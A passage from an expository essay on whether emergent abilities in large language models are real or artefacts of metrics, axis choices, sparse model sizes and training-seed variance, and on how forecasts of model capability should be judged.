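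They also generated more test questions. With the larger tests, every model scored above chance even on exact match, including those that had seemed unable to do the task. Scores fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as the formula predicts.

When the same answers are scored with two metrics, one curve jumps and the other doesn't, so only the metric can explain the difference. This is good evidence that small models had some ability that the usual test missed. The evidence that this ability improves smoothly with size is weaker, because it comes from only four models, and the largest is 26 times the size of the next largest. Schaeffer and colleagues also call the improvement predictable, but they compared their formula with the results only in general shape and made no forecast.

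Most other models with reported jumps were private, so "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" analysed their published scores. At most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics ever produced high breakthroughness, which the paper calls the emergence score. Because a high score only suggests emergence, the paper also checked a hand-labelled list published by Jason Wei, lead author of the 2022 survey. The labelled cases appeared under 4 of the 39 metrics, and multiple-choice grade and exact match accounted for more than 92% of them.

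Part of that percentage may only reflect how often BIG-Bench uses those two metrics, so it would be more informative alongside their share of all the scores. Zhao and colleagues are also mistaken to cite the other 8% as abilities that remain emergent, because those cases come from two other metrics, which may distort scores as well.

Schaeffer and colleagues also warn that with at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, some curves will probably look like jumps by chance. They put the number of combinations at around a million. Their figures multiply to 88,000, which is still enough to support their argument.

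BIG-Bench had made outputs available for one model family, Google's LaMDA. Schaeffer and colleagues took tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice grade jumped and rescored them with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. The Brier score squares the gap between the probability that a model gives each option and the truth (1 for the correct option, 0 for the rest), so lower is better.

Finally, the researchers deliberately produced jumps in image models, where they knew of no reports of emergence. The errors of small networks that compress and rebuild photographs fell steadily as the networks got larger. When the researchers instead measured the share of images with an error below a chosen cut-off, that share rose sharply at a certain network size. Networks that classify handwritten characters showed similar jumps when they got credit only for classifying every image in a set correctly.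 These experiments prove that a metric can create a jump, but they can't establish that a metric created any particular jump in a language model.

Schaeffer and colleagues make a narrower claim than their paper's title suggests. They write that some reported emergent abilities appear to be mirages, and they state that they are not claiming language models cannot have such abilities. They also allow that other jumps could be real, for example if the power law for loss breaks at some scale.

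### When partial credit is the wrong measure

In his post *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei accepts that some jumps disappear under a more lenient metric, but he doubts that this makes them unimportant. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38. He writes that 37 may be closer than −2.591, but giving it partial credit does little to show whether the model can add, and any rule for assigning that credit would be arbitrary.

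Edit distance is an odd measure of arithmetic. If each digit is a token, 37 and 98 score equally well as attempts at 38, because each has one wrong digit. When the right answer is 100, an answer of 99 needs three edits, although it is off by only one. Smooth improvement in edit distance means that models get more digits right as they grow. This is a real change, but the models may not be getting closer to a method of adding.

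Wei is right about what users want, and his point is compatible with Schaeffer and colleagues' argument. Exact match measures whether a model is useful for arithmetic. Edit distance can help researchers judge whether the larger models changed suddenly or only passed a threshold that the smaller ones were approaching. A sharp rise in exact match is therefore a real change in usefulness but weak evidence of a sudden change inside the models. Predicting that rise is a separate problem, and Wei had seen no substantial evidence that the smoother metric makes it possible.

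The 2022 survey contains a stronger objection to the metric explanation. Wei and colleagues plotted performance on three emergent tasks with written answers, using every metric BIG-Bench provides for them, including BLEU, ROUGE and BLEURT, which give credit for partly correct text. All the curves rose sharply at the same point.

Schaeffer and colleagues reply that a metric can give partial credit and still produce a sharp curve. BLEU compares runs of up to four words with a reference answer and multiplies the results, so a perfect three-word answer can score zero because it contains no four-word run. In their simulations, both BLEU and a version of ROUGE fell sharply when the error rate per token rose only slightly, for example from 5% to 10%. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because they ran no such simulation for BLEURT, and a metric that can produce a jump by itself may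 still be measuring a real one.

### Tasks on which loss bends too

Schaeffer and colleagues' argument requires a smooth loss on the specific task, but scaling laws describe the loss on text in general. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that the loss on one kind of question need not follow the general loss.

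On some tasks, the sharp change apparently doesn't disappear when performance is measured by loss. Wei's main example is transliteration from the International Phonetic Alphabet, where LaMDA's loss on the correct answers has a large kink at the scale where the usual score starts to rise sharply. On modified arithmetic, the loss curve is only slightly smoother than the score. The earlier survey by Wei and colleagues described an "elbow" in the loss for both tasks and for a third, unscrambling words. If loss starts to fall faster at that point, the change is real, though the usual score exaggerates it.

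GPT-3's addition scores support the same conclusion. Schaeffer and colleagues' formula sets the score at exp(−k × loss), so k × loss is minus the natural logarithm of the score. For the scores in Brown and colleagues' paper, that gives 6.5 at 125 million parameters, 4.7 at 6.7 billion, 2.5 at 13 billion and 0.2 at 175 billion. The implied loss falls by 28% while the models grow more than fiftyfold, and then by 47% when they roughly double, which doesn't fit a single power law. Either the loss on these sums starts to fall faster at around 6.7 billion parameters, or the formula fails at low scores, perhaps because the small models' few successes came from unusually easy sums. Schaeffer and colleagues couldn't have seen this change in their experiment, because the 13-billion-parameter model was not among the four they could use.

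Wei also mentions tasks on which scores fall over several model sizes and then rise sharply. He doubts that another metric would make such a curve smooth. He must be right in the simple model, because there the score can fall only if the loss rises.

Du and colleagues tested the metric explanation by training models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens and evaluating copies saved during training. On the MMLU exam, a Chinese counterpart called C-Eval, and school mathematics problems in English and Chinese, every model stayed at chance until its training loss fell to about 2.2. Performance on the two exams still began to improve at the same loss when they rescored them with the probability of the correct option and with the Brier score, neither of which has a threshold.

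In the same models, scores on other multiple-choice tests, such as the reading test RACE, improved smoothly from the start, so accuracy on multiple-choice questions does not always produce a flat start. Du and colleagues suspect that the difficulty of the questions explains the difference. However, scores on the harder tasks rose gradually once the loss had fallen below 2.2. The flat stretch and later climb therefore remained after the change of metric, but the climb was less abrupt than the near-instant transition that Schaeffer and colleagues set out to explain.

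The Brier score did fall somewhat before the threshold, but Du and colleagues warn that a lower score doesn't always mean better performance. On questions with four options, a model that knows none of the answers gets an average Brier score of 1.5 if it puts all its probability on one option at random. If it gives every option 25% instead, its score drops to 0.75, even though it still knows none of the answers.

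Wei and colleagues found something like this in LaMDA, the model family that Schaeffer and colleagues rescored. On three emergent multiple-choice tasks, loss fell on both the correct and the incorrect options as models grew, because larger models gave less extreme probabilities. The two losses diverged only at the scale where accuracy rose substantially. So part of LaMDA's smooth improvement under the Brier score may come from spreading probability more evenly, without getting better at identifying the correct option.

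Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022), in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, found a similar result in OPT, Meta's family of models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. They tested six BIG-Bench tasks with a breakthrough pattern. In the two largest models, accuracy began to rise and the gap between correct and incorrect options began to widen only when perplexity on general text dropped below 8. They still interpret their results as supporting Schaeffer and colleagues, because each model's accuracy on these tasks grew smoothly over the course of training.

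Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with another continuous metric. Exact match fails an answer if any token is wrong, so they took the highest loss on any token in each answer and averaged it over the test. Small models of the same size, trained with different seeds, still fell into two separate groups, one good at long additions and one bad. Most recent writers accept that the metric is part of the explanation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that the metric accounts for some reported jumps but not all of them.

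### The choice of axes

Another criticism is that the jumps come from plotting scale on a logarithmic axis. Wei confirmed that GPT-3's score on the BIG-Bench arithmetic test still climbs steeply from about 7 to 13 billion parameters on an ordinary axis. He defends the logarithmic axis as the natural default because developers increase model size multiplicatively. Google's PaLM models, for instance, have 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters.

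Measuring scale in parameters or in training compute can affect sharpness as much as the spacing between models does. The GPT-3 models were all trained on the same amount of text, so their compute grows almost exactly in line with their parameters. LaMDA's larger models were trained on more text than its smaller ones. From the LaMDA model with 29 billion parameters to the one with 137 billion, the parameter count grows by a factor of 4.7 and training compute by a factor of 24. On a logarithmic axis, the same rise in score is therefore spread over twice the width when scale is measured in compute instead of parameters, and looks half as steep.

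The vertical axis allows a similar choice. Wei reports that emergent curves keep their shape when he plots the logarithm of the error rate. This is to be expected. On three-digit addition, the smallest GPT-3 model has an error rate of 99.85% and the sixth-smallest has one of 99.1%, which are almost the same on any axis. Their accuracies, 0.15% and 0.9%, differ by a factor of six, which a logarithmic axis for accuracy would show clearly. Wei avoids that axis because accuracy is often zero, and zero has no logarithm, but a large enough test removes most of the zeros. With accuracy on a logarithmic axis, GPT-3's addition scores are no longer flat at the start, but they still turn upwards after 6.7 billion parameters, where accuracy rises ninefold as the model roughly doubles in size.

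## How do the model sizes and training runs chosen change the verdict?

Developers can afford to train only a limited number of model sizes, so a scaling curve often has between three and eight points, and each point usually comes from a single training run. Both limits affect how sharp the curve looks. When two neighboring sizes are far apart, the curve doesn't show whether performance rose gradually or suddenly between them, and a single run can score unusually high or low by chance.

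### What a gap between two sizes can show

Suppose that a score only ever rises with model size. GPT-3's climb from 8.4% to 80.4% on three-digit addition, between 13 and 175 billion parameters, then took at most 3.8 doublings, the width of the gap. At some point the curve must also be at least as steep as it is on average, so

steepest slope ≥ (s₂ − s₁) / log₂(N₂/N₁),

where s₁ and s₂ are the scores at sizes N₁ and N₂. For addition, this gives at least 19 points per doubling.

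The two scores can't establish anything finer than these two limits. They fit an even climb between the two model sizes, but also a curve that stays at 8.4% up to 100 billion parameters and reaches 80.4% at 101 billion. More test questions would make both scores more precise but wouldn't narrow the gap between the model sizes.

DeepMind's Gopher models, which Ganguli and colleagues used as their second example of an abrupt gain, have a much wider gap. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) describes six models, with 44 million, 117 million, 417 million, 1.4 billion, 7.1 billion and 280 billion parameters. The largest is 39 times the size of the next, with no model in between. On the MMLU exam, the four largest scored 25.7%, 27.3%, 29.5% and 60.0%. The last gain of 30.5 points is spread over 5.3 doublings in size, so the scores establish only that the slope reached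 at least 5.8 points per doubling somewhere in the gap.

The scores show that the curve bends, but not whether it bends gradually or abruptly. Between 1.4 and 7.1 billion parameters, the MMLU score rose by about 0.9 points per doubling, so somewhere in the gap it must have risen at least six times as fast.

Every comparison between the largest Gopher model and the smaller ones spans the same gap in model size. On 79 of the 152 tasks Rae and colleagues compared, the largest model beat the best smaller one by more than 25% in relative terms. They wrote that scale seems to "unlock" an ability on some tasks, such as spotting figures of speech, where accuracy rose from 16.8% to 52.7%. On the high-school part of the reading test RACE, it rose from 30.6% to 71.6%. In Du and colleagues' models, RACE scores improved smoothly from the start of training. Those models differed from Gopher in data and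 length of training, so this doesn't settle how the ability developed between Gopher's two largest sizes, but it makes gradual improvement quite plausible.

Ganguli and colleagues' third example has a much narrower gap between model sizes, only one doubling. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) tested Google models with 244 million to 137 billion parameters on short programming problems, drawing 80 attempts at each problem from each model. Ganguli and colleagues cite a rise from 6% to 13% in the share of attempts that worked. That rise is small, but because it occurs within one doubling, the guaranteed slope is slightly higher than the one for Gopher's thirty-point gain on MMLU.

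| Models and task | Gap, in parameters | Doublings | Gain, in points | Guaranteed slope, in points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, three-digit addition | 13 to 175 billion | 3.8 | 72 | 19 |
| Gopher, RACE (high school) | 7.1 to 280 billion | 5.3 | 41 | 7.7 |
| Google models, working programs | 68 to 137 billion | 1.0 | 7 | 6.9 |
| Gopher, MMLU | 7.1 to 280 billion | 5.3 | 30.5 | 5.8 |

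The slopes are calculated from the published scores. The hypothetical exact-match curve for ten-token answers, which is derived from a steadily falling loss, has a maximum slope of about 15 points per doubling. The Gopher and Google scores are therefore consistent with a gentler curve, and only the addition scores require a steeper one.

The limits also apply only to the part of the increase between the two sizes. Austin and colleagues had no model above 137 billion parameters, so 13% could have been the beginning of a much larger increase or close to a plateau. The 13% also depended on the prompt. The largest model's share of working attempts was 10.2% with no solved examples in the prompt and 16.8% with three, a difference almost as large as the gain from doubling the model's size.

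A smaller comparison by Austin and colleagues, on 100 of the problems, gives better evidence of a bend. The share of working attempts was 4.5% at 8 billion parameters, 8.0% at 68 billion and 20.8% at 137 billion, a rise of about 1.2 points per doubling of model size in the first step and 12.6 in the second. The pattern was similar after the researchers edited the problems to make them clearer, with shares of 7.4%, 13.0% and 31.9%. But when they counted a problem as solved if any of the 80 attempts worked, the score on the full test rose in a straight line with the logarithm of model size.

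Scores sometimes fall as models grow, but all of the above assumes they never do. On MMLU's high-school statistics questions, the four Gopher models scored 38.4%, 25.5%, 47.2% and 50.0%, in order of size. If a score can fall, it may rise and fall several times between two tested model sizes, and there may be no single transition whose width can be bounded.

### How the choice of sizes changes breakthroughness

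Breakthroughness is the total gain divided by the typical change between neighbouring model sizes, so adding or removing models can change it even if the underlying curve stays the same. The values below are original calculations, not published results.

A score that rises in a straight line has a breakthroughness of 4 when measured with five evenly spaced models and 50 when measured with 51, although the line is equally steep in both cases.

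The invented exact-match curve is even more sensitive. On its five sizes, from 0.1 to 1,000 billion parameters, breakthroughness is 3.7. Adding three smaller models, with 10 million, 1 million and 100,000 parameters, raises it to about 19,000. The same formula gives all three a score of practically zero, so the median of the seven steps is now the one from 0.1 to 1 billion parameters, which is 0.0045 percentage points. The total gain is still 85.5 points.

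If the five models had instead been evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale between 10 billion and 1 trillion parameters, breakthroughness and linearity would both be 3.9, close to the 4 that five models on a perfectly straight line would score. The same curve can therefore look almost straight or extremely abrupt, depending on which part of it the developer tested.

The same thing happens with real scores. GPT-3's breakthroughness on three-digit addition is 321 with all eight models and 11 without the four smallest, although both sets include the jump from 8.4% to 80.4%. Small models cost little to train, so it's easy to add more of them to the flat part of a curve. Wei mentions a related problem with the definition of emergence. A model with one or two parameters would perform at random on most tasks, so almost any ability is absent from small enough models. He credits Tal Linzen with suggesting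 that a claim of emergence should specify a minimum size.

The verdict can also depend on model sizes that were never trained. Gopher's four MMLU scores give a breakthroughness of 15.6. Suppose DeepMind had trained four more models, with about 15, 31, 64 and 134 billion parameters. The published scores are compatible with an even climb through the gap, which would have given a breakthroughness of 5.6, and with a score that stayed at 29.5% until the last step, which would have made breakthroughness infinite.

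### Would enough sizes make every curve smooth?

One objection to emergence is that any jump would disappear if developers trained models at close enough sizes. Wei gives the example of a 1,000,000-parameter model that scores 50%, which is chance on a two-option test, and one with 1,000,001 parameters that scores 90%. Nobody expects a single parameter to make that much difference. Schaeffer and colleagues similarly list too few large models as one of three causes of apparent sharpness, along with the metric and the number of test questions.

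Wei calls the objection reasonable in theory but points out that developers don't have models at such closely spaced sizes. Even if they did, and the curve were smooth, he would still find it notable that performance is flat below some size and rises above it. He argues that extrapolating the flat part wouldn't predict the rise.

The objection works against claims of a literal jump, but a continuous curve can still be very steep. If a score climbed continuously from 10% to 90% between 50 and 55 billion parameters, developers who double the size of each model would still go from failure to success in one step. Testing more closely spaced sizes may also make a curve look sharper. For example, the missing Gopher models could have shown that nearly all of the gain on MMLU came within one doubling.

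Wei's reply is mainly about unpredictability. He drops the claim that performance jumps instantaneously, but argues that a forecaster with only the flat scores couldn't have predicted the bend in the curve.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, got many more data points without training any models by combining public model families, most of which come in only three to five sizes. Because one developer may get a better model than another from the same amount of compute, they replaced compute with a measure of general capability. They collected the results of 77 models from 21 families on standard tests and found that a single weighted average of each model's results accounted for nearly 80% of the variation between models. Within a family, this average rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training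 compute.

Several supposedly emergent abilities followed a smooth S-shaped curve when plotted against capability scores of this kind. Ruan and colleagues also report predicting the upper part of the curve from weaker models, which counts against Wei's reply for those tasks.

An S-shaped curve can still be steep, and its steepness against compute depends on the model family. In Ruan and colleagues' equations, the steepness is the product of two rates: how quickly the task score rises with general capability, and how quickly the family gains capability as compute grows. If one family gains capability twice as fast as another with each doubling of compute, its task score will rise by the same amount in half as many doublings. The task could look sharp in the first family and gradual in the second, even if many model sizes were tested in both.

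Testing more model sizes helps less if chance affects the result of each training run. Model sizes that differ by one parameter should have almost the same average score across training runs, but two individual models might score differently even if they are the same size.

### Training the same model hundreds of times

Training starts from random weights and usually presents the data in a random order. A number called the seed determines both, so changing it gives a different training run for an otherwise identical model. Zhao and colleagues trained small models on two tasks, with 250 seeds at each model size for counting and 200 for addition.

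In the counting task, a model gets two numbers and must write every number from the first to the second. Training examples had up to 30 numbers, and the test required 60. In the addition task, the training sums had up to 35 digits and the test sums had 40. Both tests measure whether a model has learned a procedure that works on longer problems than those in its training data. To make addition easier to learn, the researchers had the models write the answer backwards and marked the position of each digit.

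At many model sizes, the scores on the addition test formed two clusters. Some runs could add the longer numbers and others mostly failed, with few in between. Each model answered 64,000 test questions, so the clusters can't be due to too few questions. They remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure based on loss.

Two clusters of scores can produce a jump. Suppose, for example, that a failed run scores 2%, a successful run scores 90%, and the chance of success rises steadily over five model sizes.

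| Size | Chance that a run succeeds | Average score over many runs | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.8% | 2% |
| 2 | 30% | 28.4% | 2% |
| 3 | 50% | 46.0% | 2% and 90% equally |
| 4 | 70% | 63.6% | 90% |
| 5 | 90% | 81.2% | 90% |

The average score rises in a straight line, but a developer who trains only one model at each size doesn't see the average. The developer has a 57% chance of getting a curve that stays at 2% and then jumps once to 90%. The jump can come between any two consecutive sizes, but is most likely just before or just after the third. There is a 41% chance that the score falls at least once as models get larger, and a 2% chance that all five models fail or all five succeed.

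When Zhao and colleagues connected the counting scores from seed 93 across model sizes, the curve jumped abruptly, while the curve for seed 205 was nearly straight. They note that a seed has no consistent meaning across sizes, because the same number produces unrelated starting weights in a larger network. The seed 93 curve therefore jumps because one model happened to score in the lower cluster and the next size up in the upper one, not because the seed makes models learn suddenly. A smooth curve can result when every model scores in the same cluster and the scores in that cluster improve gradually with size.

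In the addition task, the most common score jumped at a certain model size, while the average rose more evenly. This is expected when runs fall into a low-scoring and a high-scoring cluster, because the most common score has to jump once the upper cluster becomes the larger one, even if runs shift between them very slowly. Zhao and colleagues also measured the share of runs that scored above 20% and the average score of those runs. Both rose gradually, except for a larger change between two-layer and three-layer models.

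They interpret that exception as a minimum capacity for the task. Below it, no run learns to add longer numbers. Just above it, some runs succeed, and at larger sizes most do. A developer who trained only one run per size would probably miss the point where some runs begin to succeed, and might mistake the point where most succeed for the minimum. In the counting task, single-layer models were almost perfect at the lengths they were trained on but never learned to count beyond them, at any width the researchers tried.

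The second cluster seemed to appear abruptly, but here too the choice of model sizes limits what anyone can conclude. When Zhao and colleagues varied width instead of depth, the change came between models with one and two attention heads per layer. Attention heads select which earlier tokens the network uses, and the models with two were twice as wide. Doubling the width roughly quadruples the parameters in each layer. The threshold could lie anywhere in that fourfold range, and the share of successful runs could have risen quickly or slowly within it. Depth can only be increased by whole layers, which limits how finely it can be tested.

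Repeated runs can also explain why some scores fall before they rise. In the counting task, the average score across all runs first fell and then rose as the models got wider. The initial fall came from a smaller share of runs succeeding, since the average among successful runs, which Zhao and colleagues defined here as those above 50%, rose throughout. It is unknown whether any of the dips Wei found in the scores of large models have the same cause, because he had no repeated runs to compare.

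An ability can therefore seem absent at a model size that is capable of learning it. In the invented example, only one training run in ten succeeds at the smallest size, so a developer who trains a single model of that size has a nine in ten chance of reporting failure. Whether an ability counts as "not present" depends on chance differences between training runs as well as on the models and prompts tried.

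### Larger models and other tasks

Training a large language model from scratch 80 times would be far too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues started with two trained Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer with random numbers, then trained the whole model further on a mixture of news text and practice questions for MMLU. They describe 80 such runs for each mixture, although an appendix gives 20 for the larger model.

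When MMLU questions made up 5% of the training mixture, most runs of the smaller model scored close to 0%. At 10%, the runs split into one cluster near 0% and another at 25% or above. With more than 20%, all the runs scored around or above 25%. The larger model needed fewer MMLU questions. With 10% in the mixture, all its runs already scored around or above 25%.

A score near 0%, far below chance, means the model isn't choosing one of the four options. The two clusters mainly separate models that had relearned how to answer a multiple-choice question from models that hadn't. That is a real ability, and Zhao and colleagues think it accounts for the jumps on MMLU in ordinary scaling curves. But their result provides little evidence about whether models acquire knowledge of law or medicine in the same way.

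The runs on the 10% mixture also formed two clusters in their loss on MMLU, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single cluster (p < 0.001). At 5%, clusters were visible in the loss but not in accuracy. The distribution of loss on the training text had a single smooth peak, so the runs had not simply split into generally good and generally bad models.

In a third experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained small models from scratch on English sentences and tested whether they could turn statements into questions. The training examples allowed two rules. In "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the correct rule moves "does" to the front because it belongs to the main clause, and the wrong rule moves "doesn't" because it comes first. The researchers trained 80 models in each condition. When 90% of the relevant sentences favoured the correct rule, models with three layers clustered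 around 70% accuracy. Most models with six layers scored 100%, but some scored 0%. The larger models applied a rule more consistently, but it was not always the correct one. A researcher who trained one model of each size could have seen a 30-point improvement or a 70-point decline.

These experiments show that two clusters can produce a sharp curve, but they are much weaker evidence about whether this happened in GPT-3 or Gopher. The addition and counting models were small enough to train in a few hours on a single chip. The tests also used longer problems than those in training, and earlier studies that Zhao and colleagues cite had already found that runs differ widely on unfamiliar kinds of problem. Differences on familiar problems tend to be small, and three-digit sums are probably closer to GPT-3's training data than 40-digit sums were to the data used to train these models.

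The Qwen experiment uses real language models, but it doesn't train them repeatedly from scratch. All the runs at one size began with the same weights outside the two replaced parts, so they may have varied less than independent runs would. But removing those parts may also have created an obstacle that doesn't exist in normal training, which would make the results vary more. The experiment used only two model sizes, and much of the evidence that the clusters change gradually comes from varying the training mixture, not the scale of the model.

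### Do other repeated runs vary as much?

Training varied less in the largest set of repeated runs of ordinary language models. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) extended Pythia, a family of public models intended for research on training, with nine new seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. With the original models, that makes ten runs per size. *PolyPythias* compared the models' test scores, internal representations of language and training phases, and generally found highly consistent training across seeds and sizes, with a few outlier runs.

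This is reassuring about the general course of training, but it doesn't contradict Zhao and colleagues, who also found that overall loss varied smoothly. A model with 410 million parameters may be too small for many of the abilities called emergent, and if every run fails, the runs will agree with one another. Ten runs can also miss a rare success. If one run in ten succeeds on average, there is a 35% chance that all ten will fail.

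*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) used Pythia models of the same five sizes, again with ten runs each, and found much more variation on particular tasks. It focuses on when abilities appear during training, and found that some appeared suddenly and at random points, when a model learned which earlier tokens to attend to for the task.

Random timing could explain why final scores form two clusters. Suppose each run acquires an ability suddenly, at an unpredictable moment, and all runs stop after the same amount of training. Runs that have acquired the ability by then will score well, and the rest will score badly. If larger models tend to acquire it earlier, more of their runs will finish in the upper cluster. On this account, some low-scoring runs would have acquired the ability with more training, so the size at which it seems to emerge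 would depend partly on when the developer stopped training.

Sudden learning can still happen at a consistent time. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) examined when models develop induction heads, attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. For instance, if "Mrs Dalloway" has appeared earlier in a text, an induction head helps to predict "Dalloway" the next time "Mrs" comes up. The study varied the number and length of the texts in each training step. It repeated six of these combinations with three random seeds each, and induction heads appeared at nearly the same point in training for each seed.

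Three runs of any one combination would be weak evidence, but the 18 runs together are more convincing. If each run had a 20% chance of developing induction heads at a very different time, the chance that none of the 18 would do so is only 2%. Induction heads seem to form at a reproducible point in training, so random variation probably doesn't explain every sudden change.

Small numbers of runs can be more misleading when the outcomes fall into two clusters. *Below the Noise Floor* (2026) reports such clusters in small models trained to imitate larger ones, with three to six seeds per condition. In one condition with three seeds, a run collapsed to 0.9%, which the researchers saw only in their last batch of runs. They don't claim to know how often such collapses happen. The study doesn't compare model sizes, but it illustrates how easily a researcher could stop too early and miss the second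 cluster.

The invented example shows roughly how many runs are needed. At the middle size, where half the runs succeed, an average over three runs has a standard error of 25 points. The error is still 14 points with ten runs and falls to 3 with 200. Three runs also have a one-in-four chance of all landing in the same cluster, which would make the result look reliable. Seeing each score is therefore more useful than seeing an average with an error bar.

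Such numbers are out of reach for the largest models. Berti and colleagues cite Sun and Wang (2025), who argue that most evidence for sharp jumps comes from a handful of flagship models, and that researchers have rarely given it the statistical scrutiny routine in cognitive science. GPT-3's addition curve has one score at each size. Without other runs, we can't tell whether the 13-billion-parameter model's 8.4% was typical for its size, or whether another seed would have produced 1% or 60%.

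## What does it take to say that a prediction failed?

A forecast can fail only if somebody has said what it was a forecast of. The remark that nobody could have predicted GPT-3's addition names no forecaster, no data and no margin of error, so it's hard to say what would refute it. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) proposes a stricter definition. In words, it is roughly

unpredictability = the lowest average error that any method in a stated group can achieve.

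The definition of unpredictability requires a group of forecasting methods that all stay within a fixed budget, for example of data or computing power. It also requires a horizon (how far ahead the forecast looks) and a rule for scoring errors. Adding a better method to the group lowers unpredictability, so predictability "depends on the power of the predictors".

Some prediction error can remain however good the methods are. If half of all training runs at a given model size score 2% and half score 90%, a forecast of 46% for the next run will be 44 points off, even though it is exactly right for the average of many runs.

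### Six details of a forecast

A claim that a language model is unpredictable should first name the quantity being predicted, such as a loss, a score on one task or an average over many tasks, because one may be predictable when another is not. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) summarises work by Owen (2024), who modelled results on BIG-Bench and found that he could predict overall performance but not performance on individual tasks.

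The claim should also state which data the forecaster may use. In *Retrospective on 'GPT-4 Predictions' After the Release of GPT-4*, an outsider who had based forecasts on what was known about GPT-3 and similar models conceded that OpenAI's own were probably more accurate, because the company had full information about both GPT-3 and GPT-4. According to *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024), one can generally estimate a model's final loss from about a third of the way through training. A forecast that uses partial results from the training run is therefore much easier to get right than one made before the run.

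Whether a prediction failed also depends on the forecasting method and the tolerated error. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) compares two methods on 66 tasks. Logistic curves, which are S-shaped, missed the models' accuracy by 3.56 percentage points on average, while a neural network trained on the records of existing models missed by 1.99. Someone who tolerates an average error of three points would call these tasks predictable with the network but not with the logistic curves. Forecasters often don't specify a tolerance. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) points out that most methods for estimating scaling laws give a single number without a range. Readers must then decide afterwards how much error to accept.

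The last two details are the forecast distance and whether the forecast came before the result. The forecast distance is the ratio of the scale of the model being forecast to the scale of the largest model used to forecast it. The timing matters because a forecaster who already knows the result can try different curves until one fits.

Stating all six details makes the claim about GPT-3 precise but modest. A straight line through the small models' exact-match scores, extended over a forecast distance of 26 after the result was known, misses the largest model's score by about 79 points. That error is larger than any sensible tolerance would allow.

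### Two forecasters with the same small models

The invented exact-match curve for ten-token answers shows how much the method matters. Suppose two forecasters, Mira and Tomas, have results from three small models and want to predict the score at 100 billion parameters, a forecast distance of 100. Their test has 1,000 questions.

| Parameters | Exact match | Loss per token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 billion | 0% | 4 |
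| 0.32 billion | 0% | 2 |
| 1 billion | 0% | 1 |
| 100 billion, Mira's forecast | 0% | – |
| 100 billion, Tomas's forecast | 54% | 0.0625 |
| 100 billion, actual result | 54% | 0.0625 |

Mira extrapolates from the scores, which are all zero, and predicts a score of zero. Tomas extrapolates from the loss, which falls by three quarters with each tenfold increase in size, so two such increases bring it from 1 to 0.0625. He converts that loss into a score using exp(−10 × 0.0625), which gives 54%. Mira will report that the ability was unpredictable, and Tomas will report that he predicted it.

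Mira could have reached the same conclusion from exact match alone, because minus the logarithm of the score is ten times the loss and follows the same power law. But she would have needed a far larger test than she needed to measure loss, since the model with 0.32 billion parameters gets only about one answer in 500 million right.

Tomas assumes that the loss will keep falling at the same rate and that the average loss determines the score, but he can't confirm either with his small models. The second assumption is false for a test that mixes easy and hard questions. Small measurement errors also grow as he extrapolates further. Suppose he draws his line through the smallest and largest of the three models. He will forecast a score of 44% if his loss for the largest is 10% too high, and 63% if it is 10% too low. Either forecast succeeds if the tolerance is 15 points but fails if it is five.

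Forecasting a model's score on a multiple-choice test requires predicting the probabilities it gives to the wrong options as well as the correct one. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) identifies this as the reason such tests are hard to forecast. If a model gives the correct option a probability of 40%, for example, it answers correctly when the three other options have 20% each but incorrectly when one of them has 50%.

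Developers use Tomas's approach. FriendliAI's *About Delphi* describes how Marin, a team that publishes the models it trains, forecasts the performance of its Delphi models in two steps. The team first fits a scaling law to a smooth measure. It then converts that measure into accuracy or exact match, using an S-shaped curve fitted on models from outside the series.

### A score, a starting point or an ability nobody listed

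Tomas could also forecast the size at which exact match will pass 10%, which is about 11.5 billion parameters. An error can look small when measured in model size and large when measured in the score at 100 billion, or the reverse. Suppose a score climbs from 10% to 90% within one doubling of model size, and a forecaster expects the climb one doubling too late. The forecast is 80 points off at one size and nearly right at sizes well below or above it. Being off by a factor of two is a good result for someone who wants to know roughly when an ability will arrive, but a serious failure for a safety tester whose model is the size at which the forecast is 80 points off.

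Wei and colleagues concede that they could not use falling loss to predict the point at which an ability would start to appear. Predicting which abilities will appear at all is a separate problem, because a forecaster could be right about every task on a list and still be surprised by one that isn't on it.

Some abilities are easy to name but have no performance curve to extrapolate. CSET asks whether an easily measured, continuous metric could show at what scale models would start to help people plan biological attacks, and thinks such a metric would be hard to develop. The existing trials, run by the RAND Corporation, took groups of researchers hundreds of hours.

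### What OpenAI forecast about GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two forecasts that succeeded and one task on which a trend reversed. The first forecast was of GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's own program code, which was not in the training data. OpenAI fitted the curve

L(C) = aC^b + c

to the losses of smaller models. C is training compute, b is negative, and c is the loss that would remain however much compute a developer used.

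The other forecast concerned HumanEval, a test in which models write short Python functions. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI found that, approximately,

−(average of log pass rate) = αC^(−k),

where α and k are positive constants. This has the same form as the law in the invented example, so OpenAI did what Mira could have done with a large enough test.

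| | Final loss | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Loss on internal code | Average log pass rate on groups of problems |
| Data | Smaller models trained in the same way, no partial results from GPT-4 | Smaller models, only information from before GPT-4's training |
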